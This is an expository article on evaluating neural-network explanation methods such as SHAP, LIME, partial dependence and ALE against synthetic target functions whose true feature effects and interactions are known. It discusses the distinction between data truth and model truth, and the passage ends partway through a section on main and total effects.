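# Testing explanation methods for neural networks on functions whose structure is known

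## Background: explanations, additive models and two kinds of ground truth

An explainer, or explanation method, takes a trained model and describes how the model's inputs affect its output. People use explainers on neural networks because a network computes its output from thousands or billions of learned numbers, and a person can learn very little by reading them one by one. This also makes explanations hard to check, because nobody has a correct one to compare them with. One remedy is to write down a function, train a network on it or build a network from it, and then compare the explanation with the function.

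In the simplest tests, the data form a table. Each row is an example (a patient, a loan application), each column is a feature, and the network predicts one more column, the label. For a feature such as age, an explainer may return a single number, called an attribution, for either one prediction or the whole model. It may instead return a feature shape, a curve that shows how much the feature contributes to the output at each value the feature can take. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* that the curve contains more information, since the attribution for one example is the curve's height at one point.

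### Additive models and interactions

Feature shapes describe a model completely only if the model is additive, which means that its output is a sum of functions of single features:

$$g(x) = h_0 + h_1(x_1) + h_2(x_2) + \dots + h_p(x_p).$$

Statisticians also call this a generalized additive model, or GAM. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

In the function $f(x_1,x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2^2$, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 adds 3 to the output, whatever the value of $x_2$. If we add the term $2x_1x_2$, the same step adds 3 when $x_2$ is 0 and 5 when $x_2$ is 1. An additive function, which is a sum of a function of $x_1$ and a function of $x_2$, cannot reproduce that difference. The part of a function that no additive function can express is an interaction. If both features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the product averages to zero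 along either feature, so the best additive approximation leaves it out. With other input distributions, the single-feature functions can absorb part of the product. Explanation methods also differ in how they divide an interaction among its features.

A model class is the set of functions that a given kind of model can express, and the additive functions are one example. An additive model cannot express the term $2x_1x_2$, however much data one collects.

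### What the common explainers compute

Write $f$ for the model under explanation. Partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the model's average output when one fixes a feature at a chosen value and lets the other features vary as they do in the data. With two features the formula is

$$PD_1(x_1) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_1, X_2)].$$

To estimate partial dependence, a program sets the feature to the chosen value in every row and averages the predictions. This is unreliable when features are correlated. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, gives an example with 200 points scattered tightly around the line $x_2 = x_1$. Computing the partial dependence at $x_1 = 0.3$ requires the model's output at $x_1 = 0.3$ with $x_2$ near 1, where there are no data and a flexible model's output can be almost anything. Averaging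 only over rows whose $x_1$ is near 0.3 avoids the empty region, but the resulting curve also includes the effect of $x_2$, which changes along with $x_1$.

Apley's own solution, accumulated local effects, works with slopes:

$$ALE_1(x_1) = \int_{z_0}^{x_1} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}(X_1,X_2)\,\Big|\,X_1=z\right]dz - \text{constant}.$$

At each value of $x_1$, one averages the model's slope in $x_1$ over the data rows near that value, then keeps a running total of these averages from the lowest value to the highest.

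Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payout among players. Here the players are the features and the payout is the prediction:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\left[v(S^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S^R)\right].$$

$M$ is the number of features, $R$ runs over all the orders in which they could be revealed, $S^R$ is the set revealed before feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. A feature's Shapley value is thus the average change in the expected prediction when its value is revealed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee's definition of $v$ accounts for correlations among the features, but several of their approximations assume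 that the features are independent, and researchers later argued over this difference.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a small model around a single prediction:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; L(f,g,\pi_x) + \Omega(g).$$

The program makes altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a linear model with few terms, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The coefficients of this linear model are the explanation. In the formula, $G$ is the set of simple models allowed, $L$ is the weighted squared error, $\pi_x$ is the weighting by closeness, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that the original model may be so nonlinear, even near the input, that no linear model can represent it faithfully there.

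Gradient times input is the cheapest of the lot. It multiplies the model's slope in a feature by the feature's value:

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show the effect of multiplying each slope by its input, using a forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. Judged by the slopes, 1.05 and 10, the second investment looks far more important. With 100 invested in the first and 1 in the second, however, the products are 105 and 10, so the first contributes more to the forecast.

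A distilled explanation is a simple model trained to imitate the network's outputs and then read as the network's explanation. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, use additive models for this, with curves made of either splines or boosted trees:

$$\hat h_0,\dots,\hat h_p = \arg\min \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(f(x^j) - h_0 - \sum_{i} h_i(x_i^j)\Big)^2.$$

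The result is the set of curves whose sum comes closest to the network's outputs on the $n$ training examples.

These methods measure different things, so they can disagree without any of them being wrong. For example, they can return different values for $x_2$ when explaining the earlier additive function $3x_1 + x_2^2$ at the point where both features equal 0.5, with the features independent and spread evenly from −1 to 1.

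| Explainer | Result for $x_2$ |
|---|---|
| Partial dependence (centred on zero) | −0.083 |
| Accumulated local effects (centred on zero) | −0.083 |
| Shapley value | −0.083 |
| Distilled additive explanation (centred on zero) | −0.083 |
| Gradient times input | +0.5 |
| LIME coefficient, fitted on the raw features | +1 |

Some results are negative because $x_2^2 = 0.25$ is below its average over the data, one third, while others are positive because the function is rising at that point. LIME's coefficient describes the slope, so a tester who compared it with the height of the curve would mark a correct answer wrong.

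### Why real data offer no answer key

Hospital records show which patients died but not how much each patient's age added to the risk, and keeping more records would not provide that information. The correct feature shape is available only when someone knows the function that generated the labels.

Changing real data in a known way provides partial ground truth. Tan and colleagues took a dataset of bicycle rentals and doubled the number of rentals wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18, then retrained the network and distilled it again. A bump appeared in the curve for temperature, but also in the curve for "feeling temperature", a column they had not changed, whose correlation with temperature is 0.988. The experiment alone cannot show whether the second bump is a mistake by the explainer or an accurate description of the network, which may have learned to use both of the nearly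 identical columns.

When the correct explanation is unknown, explanations are usually judged by how well they predict. Lundberg and Lee proposed treating an explanation as a model in its own right, which means its predictions can be scored. Its fidelity is how well it reproduces the network's outputs, and its accuracy is how well it predicts the real labels. Both scores are useful, but neither establishes that the explanation credits the right features, because correlated features can stand in for one another. For example, suppose labels equal $x_1 + x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The rule $1.8x_1$ accounts for 90 per cent of the variance in the labels without using $x_2$.

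Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race. Race correlates with both in the data, so an explanation that cites race could match a model's predictions fairly well while being false about what the model computes. Rudin thinks this probably happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

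Competing explanations can also get similarly high scores. Tan and colleagues scored five kinds of global explanation of one network on credit data from the company FICO. All five scored between 79.28 and 79.51 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, so the scores give no reason to prefer one set of curves to another.

A model can have high fidelity to a network and still differ from it in accuracy. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and a linear model to imitate the network. The imitation matched the network with an $R^2$ (the share of variance accounted for) of 0.92. On the actual costs its $R^2$ was only 0.67, against 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the costs. In a test on Californian house prices, the training data left out the highest tenth of incomes. The imitation matched the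 network about equally well in that group and among middle incomes, but it predicted prices better than the network in the top group and worse in the middle one.

Something similar holds between whole models. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven language models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how far each deletion shifted a model's answer. Across pairs of models, the median $r^2$ was 0.718 for the answers themselves and 0.451 for the effects of the deletions. The first figure is somewhat inflated, because two models that both get most questions right will agree for that reason alone. The gap shrank when Chlenski and colleagues compared questions with the same correct answer, and it reversed on questions that both models answered correctly. The evidence is therefore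 weaker than the two medians suggest, but it still counts against inferring shared reasons from shared answers.

### Data truth and model truth

A test against a known function has a fixed sequence of parts:

target function $f^*$ → labels → network $\hat f$ → explainer → explanation

The target function $f^*$ is the known function that generates the labels, sometimes with added noise. A network trained on those labels only approximates $f^*$, and the explainer has access to the network but not to $f^*$. An explanation can therefore differ from $f^*$ because the network learned something else or because the explainer misdescribed the network. Separating these causes requires formally decomposing the error. In ordinary use, the process starts with the labels, and there is no known $f^*$.

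An explanation can therefore be judged against data truth, which is the correct explanation of the target function $f^*$, or model truth, which is the correct explanation of what the network computes. The two coincide when the network has learned $f^*$ exactly, and otherwise no explanation can match both.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same division inside the Shapley value. The formula needs $v(S)$, the expected output when one knows only the features in $S$, and there are two ways to treat the features one does not know. The interventional version draws them without regard to the known ones, which breaks any correlation. The observational version draws them as they tend to occur together with the known ones. For a linear model with coefficients $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, the interventional Shapley value is simply

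$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i),$$

so a feature with coefficient zero gets zero. The observational version has no such guarantee.

The rule $1.8x_1$ shows the difference in a few lines. Let it be the model, keep the correlation of 0.8, let the features be jointly normal, and explain the prediction at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, where the output is 1.8. The interventional values are 1.8 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. For the observational values, consider the two orders of revealing the features. If $x_1$ comes first, the expected output jumps from 0 to 1.8 and $x_2$ adds nothing. If $x_2$ comes first, one now expects $x_1$ to be 0.8, so the expected output rises to 1.44, and $x_1$ supplies only the remaining 0.36. Averaging the two orders gives 1.08 for $x_1$ and 0.72 for $x_2$. In general, with coefficient $\beta$ and correlation $\rho$,

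$$\phi_1 = \beta\left(x_1 - \tfrac{\rho x_2}{2}\right), \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{\beta\rho x_2}{2}.$$

As a description of the model, the value of 0.72 for $x_2$ is wrong, because changing $x_2$ does not change the output. It violates the Dummy axiom, which says that a feature with no effect on the model's output should get no credit. As a description of the data, its accuracy depends on the function $f^*$ that produced the labels. If $f^* = x_1 + x_2$, each feature contributes 1, and the observational pair (1.08, 0.72) is much closer to that than the interventional pair (1.8, 0). If $f^* = 1.8x_1$, then $x_2$ is a dummy feature, an input with no effect on the target function, and should get 0 instead of 0.72. The observational values are the same in both cases because the model and the correlation are the same. Being "true to the data" in the sense of Chen and colleagues means respecting the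 correlations among the inputs, which often brings an explanation closer to data truth but cannot guarantee it.

Their experiments fit this reading. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference in an American health survey, leaving out body mass index. The interventional values for body mass index were zero, but the observational values were not, because the index correlates with the features the model did use. An auditor who suspects that a model relies on a forbidden feature by proxy may want the observational values for this reason.

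For loans, Chen and colleagues preferred the interventional version of Shapley values, because a rejected applicant wants to know what would change this particular model's output. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset them to the average one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

Their example for the other side also tests explanations against a known function. They took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and generated an artificial drug response as the sum of 40 of 1,000 genes, plus noise. They then trained a Lasso on these labels. A Lasso is a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, but this advantage was partly due to the Lasso dropping features. When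 they switched to the Elastic Net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features, the interventional ranking did about as well. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas the observational calculation had taken six hours.

Critics had objected that the observational version credits features the model does not use, and that the interventional version feeds the model impossible inputs, much as partial dependence does. Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds another option, which requires knowing what causes what. In its two-feature linear examples, the causal values equal the interventional ones if a hidden common cause links the features, and the observational ones if the features influence each other in a cycle. These problems come from correlation between features. Someone designing a test can avoid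 them by making the features independent, because the interventional and observational versions then agree.

### Explanations of models read as facts about data

People who use explainers on real data often want data truth but have only a model to explain. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*. They judged that 42.5 per cent treated the explanations as evidence about the world, for example about what makes customers leave. The share was 16.1 per cent in leading journals. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) puts much of the blame on the methods' designers, who frequently publish an algorithm without stating what its output means. Users then interpret the output in their own way, sometimes causally.

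The practice would be harmless if the two kinds of ground truth usually agreed, so Wang and colleagues measured how often they do. They simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows each from known functions, varying the number of features, the correlation, the nonlinear terms and the interactions. They trained the most accurate model they could find on each dataset, then checked whether the explanation got the direction of a feature's effect and the ranking of features by importance right.

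Average performance was fairly good, but there was a long tail of failures. In the worst datasets, the rank correlation between SHAP's ordering of the features and the true ordering fell to about 0.5, and LIME's directions were little better than chance. More accurate models had better explanations, but high accuracy did not guarantee a good explanation. Ten models of one dataset had accuracies within three percentage points of each other, yet the same feature ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. Correlation among the features harmed the explanations more than any other property of the data.

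Wang and colleagues computed the true ranking for SHAP by applying SHAP to the known function, and did the same for LIME. A low score for SHAP therefore mostly reflects how far the trained model differed from the known function, along with any error in estimating the Shapley values. It is little evidence about whether Shapley values are a good way to rank features.

When the true function is unknown, they suggest training several equally accurate models and checking whether their explanations agree. In the simulations, explanations that agreed across models tended to be better, while agreement in predictions was a weaker sign of good explanations. The check is a sensible precaution, but models trained on the same correlated columns can also agree on the wrong column.

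## Choosing the target function and its inputs

Wang and colleagues could count these failures because they wrote the functions behind their datasets. Anyone who does this has to choose a formula, a distribution for its inputs, and an amount of noise to add to the labels. Each choice makes the test harder for some networks and explainers and easier for others, and some choices change the correct answer.

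### An additive function with ten inputs

Tan and colleagues designed an additive function, F1, so that the correct feature shapes are simply the terms of the formula:

$$F_1(x) = 3x_1 + x_2^3 - \pi^{x_3} + e^{-2x_4^2} + \frac{1}{2+\lvert x_5\rvert} + x_6\log\lvert x_6\rvert + \sqrt{2\lvert x_7\rvert} + \max(0,x_7) + x_8^4 + 2\cos(\pi x_8)$$

They generated 50,000 samples with ten independent inputs, each uniform between −1 and 1. The inputs $x_9$ and $x_{10}$ do not appear in the formula and serve as dummy features. The output runs from −6.62 to 8.65, with a mean of 1.15. The last column of the table follows from the formula and the uniform inputs.

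| Part of F1 | Shape | What it tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_1$ | straight line | recovery of a plain slope | 53% |
| $x_2^3$ | smooth, nearly flat around 0 | a region with almost no effect | 2.5% |
| $-\pi^{x_3}$ | falls more and more steeply | a changing slope | 11% |
| $e^{-2x_4^2}$ | smooth hump | an effect that rises and then falls | 1.5% |
| $1/(2+\lvert x_5\rvert)$ | low peak with a corner at 0 | a kink in a very weak effect | 0.04% |
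| $x_6\log\lvert x_6\rvert$ | vertical at 0, turns near ±0.37 | a sudden change between two bends | 1.3% |
| $\sqrt{2\lvert x_7\rvert}+\max(0,x_7)$ | sharp cusp at 0, higher on the right | a cusp, and two terms that share a feature | 5.5% |
| $x_8^4+2\cos(\pi x_8)$ | peak between two troughs | several turns in a strong effect | 25% |
| $x_9$, $x_{10}$ | flat | credit for a feature that does nothing | 0 |

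The curves for $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_8$ are symmetric about zero, so the best straight line through each is flat. A linear explanation would therefore give no weight to $x_8$, the second most influential feature.

Kinks and cusps mainly make the target function harder for the network to learn. Tan and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, whose root-mean-square error (RMSE) on F1 was 0.14. The curves they distilled from it followed the true ones closely but sometimes missed the sharp changes. They then picked test points where the curves were wrong, for example with $x_7$ at 0 or $x_6$ at 0.3, and the network's own error there was 0.17. The network was therefore also less accurate where the curves were wrong, which suggests that the curves reflected a real fault in the network.

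The weak term in $x_5$ shows why the size of each term also matters. Its standard deviation is only about 0.05. If the network had ignored $x_5$ but was otherwise unchanged, its error would have risen from 0.14 to about 0.15. An overall error score is therefore almost unaffected by whether an explanation got $x_5$ right, so one has to look at the curve.

### Where the parts came from

Tan and colleagues assembled F1 from functions in three earlier works. They do not say which term comes from which work, but several forms match. The power of $\pi$ and the square root of a doubled feature resemble a function that Giles Hooker used in 2004:

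$$\sqrt{2x_3}\,\pi^{x_1x_2} - x_2x_7 + \log(x_3+x_5) - \arcsin(x_4) - \frac{x_9}{x_{10}}\sqrt{x_7/x_8}$$

Hooker's function is full of interactions. Only $x_4$ acts alone, $x_6$ is a dummy, and 11 of the 45 possible pairs of features interact. F1 keeps some of the ingredients and separates them into single-feature terms. (Tan and colleagues also made a second version, F2, which puts interactions back.)

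The hump $e^{-2x_4^2}$ matches a factor in a function from Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, who also supplied the idea of adding dummies. They introduced RuleFit, a model that adds up simple if-then rules and linear terms, and tested its explanations on this target:

$$9\prod_{j=1}^{3}e^{-3(1-x_j)^2} - 0.8e^{-2(x_4-x_5)} + 2\sin^2(\pi x_6) - 2.5(x_7-x_8)$$

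Friedman and Popescu's function contains a three-way interaction, a two-way interaction, a wavy additive term and two linear terms. They chose the coefficients so that all eight features have roughly equal influence. An explainer that misses any one of them therefore makes a large error, which avoids the problem with $x_5$ in F1. F1's unequal terms are also useful, because real features differ in strength and weak ones are easy to miss.

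The range from −1 to 1 comes from *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017), and $\max(0,x_7)$ resembles a term in one of that paper's functions.

### A set of functions for detecting interactions

Tsang and colleagues wanted to use a trained network's weights to find out which features interact. Features can interact in an ordinary network only where they feed into a common nonlinear unit, so their method, Neural Interaction Detection (NID), scores a pair of features using the units in the first hidden layer. For each unit, it multiplies the smaller of the two features' absolute weights by an upper bound on how strongly that unit can affect the output. The pair's score is the sum of these products over the units.

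To check the scores they needed functions with known interactions, and they wrote down ten. The first is Hooker's, and the second is a variant of it adapted to inputs between −1 and 1. The eighth gives an idea of the rest:

$$\arccos(0.9x_{10}) + \sin(x_7\sin(x_8+x_9)) + 2^{x_3+x_4+x_5+x_7} + 2^{x_3+x_5+x_6} + x_1x_2$$

Two raised to a sum equals a product of powers of two, so the features in each exponent interact. The eighth function thus has one two-way, two three-way and one four-way interaction. Some of these interactions share features, and $x_{10}$ does not interact with any other feature. Each dataset had 30,000 rows, a third of which were used for training.

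Tsang and colleagues measured success by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen interacting pair above a randomly chosen non-interacting one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They compared NID with four older detectors: ANOVA, hierarchical lasso, RuleFit and Additive Groves, which compares tree models with and without a given interaction.

| Detector | Hooker's function | Adapted variant | Average of all ten |
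|---|---|---|---|
| ANOVA | 0.992 | 0.468 | 0.721 |
| Hierarchical lasso | 1.00 | 0.636 | 0.698 |
| RuleFit | 0.754 | 0.698 | 0.764 |
| Additive Groves | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| NID, ordinary network | 0.970 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| NID, network with separate single-feature parts | 0.995 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

ANOVA and hierarchical lasso, which both rely on quadratic models, look almost perfect on Hooker's function. On the adapted variant, ANOVA does no better than guessing. The two functions differ in their input ranges as well as their formulas, so the formula may not be the only cause of the drop. Still, testing only on Hooker's function would have produced the wrong ranking of the detectors.

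One function in the set contains the term $\sqrt{x_8^2+x_9^2+x_{10}^2}$, a three-way interaction that closely resembles the sum of three parabolas. The network with separate single-feature parts learned the parabolas instead, and NID's AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.98 with the ordinary network. Parts added to separate single-feature effects from interactions can therefore also hide an interaction. Tsang and colleagues note that the ordinary network's average AUC depends heavily on this one function.

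NID can have trouble with interlocking pairs too. For example, the sum $x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3$ has three two-way interactions but no three-way interaction. A later paper, *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (2020), also used ten synthetic datasets that mixed pairwise and higher-order interactions.

### How the inputs change the test

The oldest function still in common use is one that Jerome Friedman published in 1991:

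$$10\sin(\pi x_1x_2) + 20\left(x_3-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + 10x_4 + 5x_5$$

The target function has an interaction term, a curved term and two linear terms with different slopes, and all inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) used it with two dummy inputs in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*.

The function that Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, wrote is similar in spirit but harder:

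$$8\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{10}e^{-8x_2+4} + 3\sin(2\pi x_3x_4) + 5e^{-2(2x_5-1)^2-\frac12\left[15x_6+12(2x_5-1)^2-13\right]^2}$$

GAMI-Net is a network made of small subnetworks, each of which takes one or two features, so a user can plot what it has learned. Yang and colleagues count six single-feature effects in the formula, although only two are written as separate terms. The other four are contained in the two interaction terms. Averaged over $x_4$ between 0 and 1, the term $3\sin(2\pi x_3x_4)$ is 0 when $x_3$ is 0, about 1.9 when $x_3$ is 0.5, and 0 again when $x_3$ is 1. So $x_3$ has its own curve, and the interaction is what remains after removing the single-feature curves.

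If the inputs ran from −1 to 1 instead, the positive and negative values of $x_4$ would cancel, and $x_3$ would have no curve of its own. The correct explanation therefore depends on the input distribution as well as the formula. Yang and colleagues drew their inputs from three distributions (uniform, a truncated bell curve and a truncated exponential), so they tested against three different sets of correct curves.

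**Correlation.** F1 and most of the other functions have independent inputs, which keeps the correct answer simple. Friedman and Popescu warn that with strongly correlated inputs, even a very accurate model can contain interactions that the target function lacks. For example, if $x_2$ is nearly equal to $x_1$, $x_1x_2$ is nearly equal to $x_1^2$, and a model can fit the data almost equally well with either term.

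Heiß and colleagues included a correlated case, $x_1 + x_2^2/2 + x_1x_2$, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two features. They computed curves for well-tuned boosted trees on held-out rows and measured the mean squared error of the curve for $x_1$. When the data grew from 1,250 to 10,000 rows, the error of partial dependence fell only from 0.30 to 0.18, while that of accumulated local effects fell from 0.047 to 0.005. The likely reason is that partial dependence relies on empty regions, as Apley described, and more rows from the same distribution do little to fill them.

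**Dummy features and the number of features.** F1 has two dummy features among its ten inputs. Tan and colleagues found that the distilled curves for both were close to zero throughout. This is a mild test, since a network trained on 50,000 samples is unlikely to rely on two irrelevant inputs. Friedman and Popescu used 92 dummies among 100 inputs, with only 5,000 rows. None of the 92 had an estimated importance above 5 per cent of the relevant features' importance.

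Yang and colleagues used 100 inputs, 94 of which were dummies with no effect on the target. With uniform inputs and 10,000 rows, GAMI-Net kept exactly the six single-feature effects and two interactions in the target function. The explainable boosting machine (an additive model made of boosted trees, with some pairwise terms) kept all 100 single-feature effects and 20 interactions, and the true effects made up only about 80 per cent of its total importance. This is partly because Yang and colleagues fixed the number of interactions at 20 and the boosting machine has no step for removing useless terms, but a user reading its curves would still see effects that do not exist.

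Label noise makes models harder to train and compare. Friedman and Popescu added noise with half the standard deviation of the signal, then compared three models by average absolute error, scaled so that always predicting the median gives an error of 1.

| Model | Error on noisy labels | Error on the target function |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Additive | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| With interactions | 0.49 | 0.18 |

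Allowing interactions reduces the additive model's error by 20 per cent when measured against the noisy labels, and by 58 per cent when measured against the noiseless function, which is possible only if the function is known. This difference is a good reason to score a model against the noiseless function even when it was trained on noisy labels.

**Sample size.** A small sample can make an explanation inaccurate even when the model is perfect. Heiß and colleagues computed explanations directly from the known function, without training a model, on samples of 10 to a million rows. The squared error of partial dependence was roughly inversely proportional to the number of rows for a feature with interactions, and negligible at every sample size for a feature without them. Accumulated local effects needed more data because the method averages over the rows in each interval of a feature's range,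 and a small sample can leave some intervals empty.

### Writing the explanation as an equation

All these tests treat a formula as the correct explanation. In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues propose a general version of this approach. They write the explanation of each class as a canonical equation, generate data from that equation, and translate the equation into the format of whichever explainer is being tested.

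Their smallest dataset imitates loan decisions with three features that take whole-number values: job situation $x_1$ (from 2, no job, to 5), credit score $x_2$ (0 to 3) and debt relative to income $x_3$ (0 to 3). An applicant with a job scores

$$8(x_1-2)^2 + 3x_2^3 - x_3^4 + 4$$

and gets the loan if the score is at least 32. Amiri and colleagues dropped 10 of the 64 possible combinations as unrealistic, which left 54 rows. Applicants without a job have a separate equation, $3x_2^3 + x_3^4 + 12$, in which more debt raises the score. This may be a misprint, but if not, the dataset has realistic column names and an unrealistic rule. The two larger datasets use equations for the energy consumed in travel, with 504,000 and 2.6 million rows, and each class has its own variation of the basic equation.

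They trained networks on all three datasets and explained the predictions with LIME, which returns one coefficient per feature. The equations contain no such coefficients, so for each example they took the nearest rows in the dataset and fitted the same kind of linear model that LIME fits to altered copies of the example. They used that model's coefficients as the correct answer.

LIME's average agreement with these coefficients, on a scale where 1 is best, was 0.47 for loans with 25 points per explanation, 0.76 for travel time with 1,000 and 0.82 for travel distance with 5,000. Amiri and colleagues concluded that more points give better explanations. On the loan data alone, however, the score fell from 0.60 with 5 points to 0.47 with 25 and 0.41 with 50. They attributed the high score at 5 points to a flaw in the reference. With so few rows, many of the "correct" coefficients were zero,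 which shortened the distances. This flaw does not explain the further fall from 25 to 50 points. They also rescaled the distances separately for each dataset and setting, so the averages are not really comparable.

The translation also limits the test because both sets of coefficients come from the same fitting procedure, so the score mostly reflects whether LIME's altered copies resemble rows that could exist. Recognising this led Amiri and colleagues to their most useful suggestion, which is to tell LIME what values each feature can take. But the equation's only role in this comparison is to label the rows. A canonical equation is a stricter standard when the explainer's output has a direct counterpart in it, as feature shapes do in F1.

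### Whether such functions resemble real tasks

A sum of cosines, cusps and logarithms does not resemble the way real features determine credit risk or hospital mortality. Real features are correlated, often take only a few values, and affect the outcome in ways that a simple formula would not capture. An explainer could therefore do well on F1 and badly on a hospital's records. Friedman and Popescu addressed a small part of this problem by giving each input only ten possible values.

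Heiß and colleagues answer it with physics. Alongside Friedman's function, they used an equation from Richard Feynman's lectures for the interference of two waves, and they give the limited realism of standard test functions as their reason:

$$\sqrt{x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2\cos(\theta_1-\theta_2) + x_2^2}$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the heights of the two waves, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are their phases, and the result is the height of the combined wave. Waves of height 3 and 1 combine to 4 when they are in step and to 2 when they are exactly out of step. The heights range from 0.1 to 10, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and the phases cover the full circle. There are also two dummy inputs.

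The equation is real, but it is an awkward test for feature shapes. The output depends on the phases only through their difference, so its average over every value of $\theta_2$ is the same for any $\theta_1$. The correct curve for each phase is therefore a flat line, like the curve for a dummy input. An explainer that returns only feature shapes could treat the phases as irrelevant and still get a perfect score. The equation is also smooth and has six independent inputs, including the dummies, so it resembles a table of loan applicants little more than Friedman's function does. Heiß and colleagues reached consistent conclusions on all three of their functions, which is some evidence that the choice of function mattered little for their question, but they explained additive models and boosted trees, not neural networks.

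People who design a method often design its test, which is a more serious problem than unfamiliar formulas. Using many different functions is a better reply because it addresses this problem. Friedman and Popescu acknowledge that they constructed a function with 30 linear terms to show the benefit of adding linear terms to their rules. The linear terms helped a great deal on that function, but made practically no difference on 100 randomly generated target functions. Yang and colleagues likewise say that GAMI-Net is likely to do better when the true curves are smooth, as in their own test function, and that the boosting machine could do better when they are made of steps.

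A varied set of test functions still covers only the kinds its designer thought of, so good results on it are weak evidence that a method will work on a new dataset. Bad results are stronger evidence, since a method that cannot find an interaction among ten independent inputs is unlikely to find one among fifty correlated ones. Tsang and colleagues then applied NID to California house prices, where it found a strong interaction between longitude and latitude. That makes sense because price depends on location, but there is no known formula against which to check the weaker pairs it found.

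## Working out the correct explanation of a known function

The correct feature shapes of F1 are easy to find because every term in its formula contains a single feature and its inputs are independent. If two features share a term, or the inputs are correlated, more than one set of curves can describe the function correctly. The tester then has to choose one set as the reference, and that choice can determine which explainer scores best.

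### One function, several descriptions

As the test function for GAMI-Net showed, a feature can have a curve of its own without having a separate term in the formula. The product $x_1x_2$, an example from the textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition*, is a simpler case. For independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, one can write it as

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14 + \tfrac12\left(x_1-\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac12\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right) + \left(x_1-\tfrac12\right)\left(x_2-\tfrac12\right).$$

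This version has a rising straight line for each feature. The two lines account for 86 per cent of the variance, and the interaction accounts for the remaining 14 per cent.

Features that are always 0 or 1 allow the same freedom. AND equals 1 when both inputs are 1, and OR equals 1 when at least one of them is. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows that their interactions differ only in sign, although they look like two different kinds. The table splits AND into parts, assuming all four input combinations are equally common.

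| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | AND | Constant | Part for $x_1$ | Part for $x_2$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

OR has the same single-feature parts as AND, a constant of 0.75, and the same interaction with its signs reversed. A model could therefore represent AND as a pure interaction or as two single-feature parts plus a smaller interaction, with identical predictions. The interaction's share of the variance also depends on the data. For AND, it is 5 per cent if each input is independently 1 in 90 per cent of rows, and 82 per cent if each is 1 in 10 per cent of rows.

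### Main, total and distributed effects

Tan and colleagues describe the options with three terms. Suppose a function contains single-feature terms $e_i(x_i)$ and interaction terms $e_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$. The main effect of a feature is its own term $e_i$, with every interaction ignored. Its total effect adds all the interactions it takes part in:

$$T_i = e_i(x_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} e_{ij}(x_i,x_j).$$

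A distributed effect lies between the two and gives each feature a share of the interaction.

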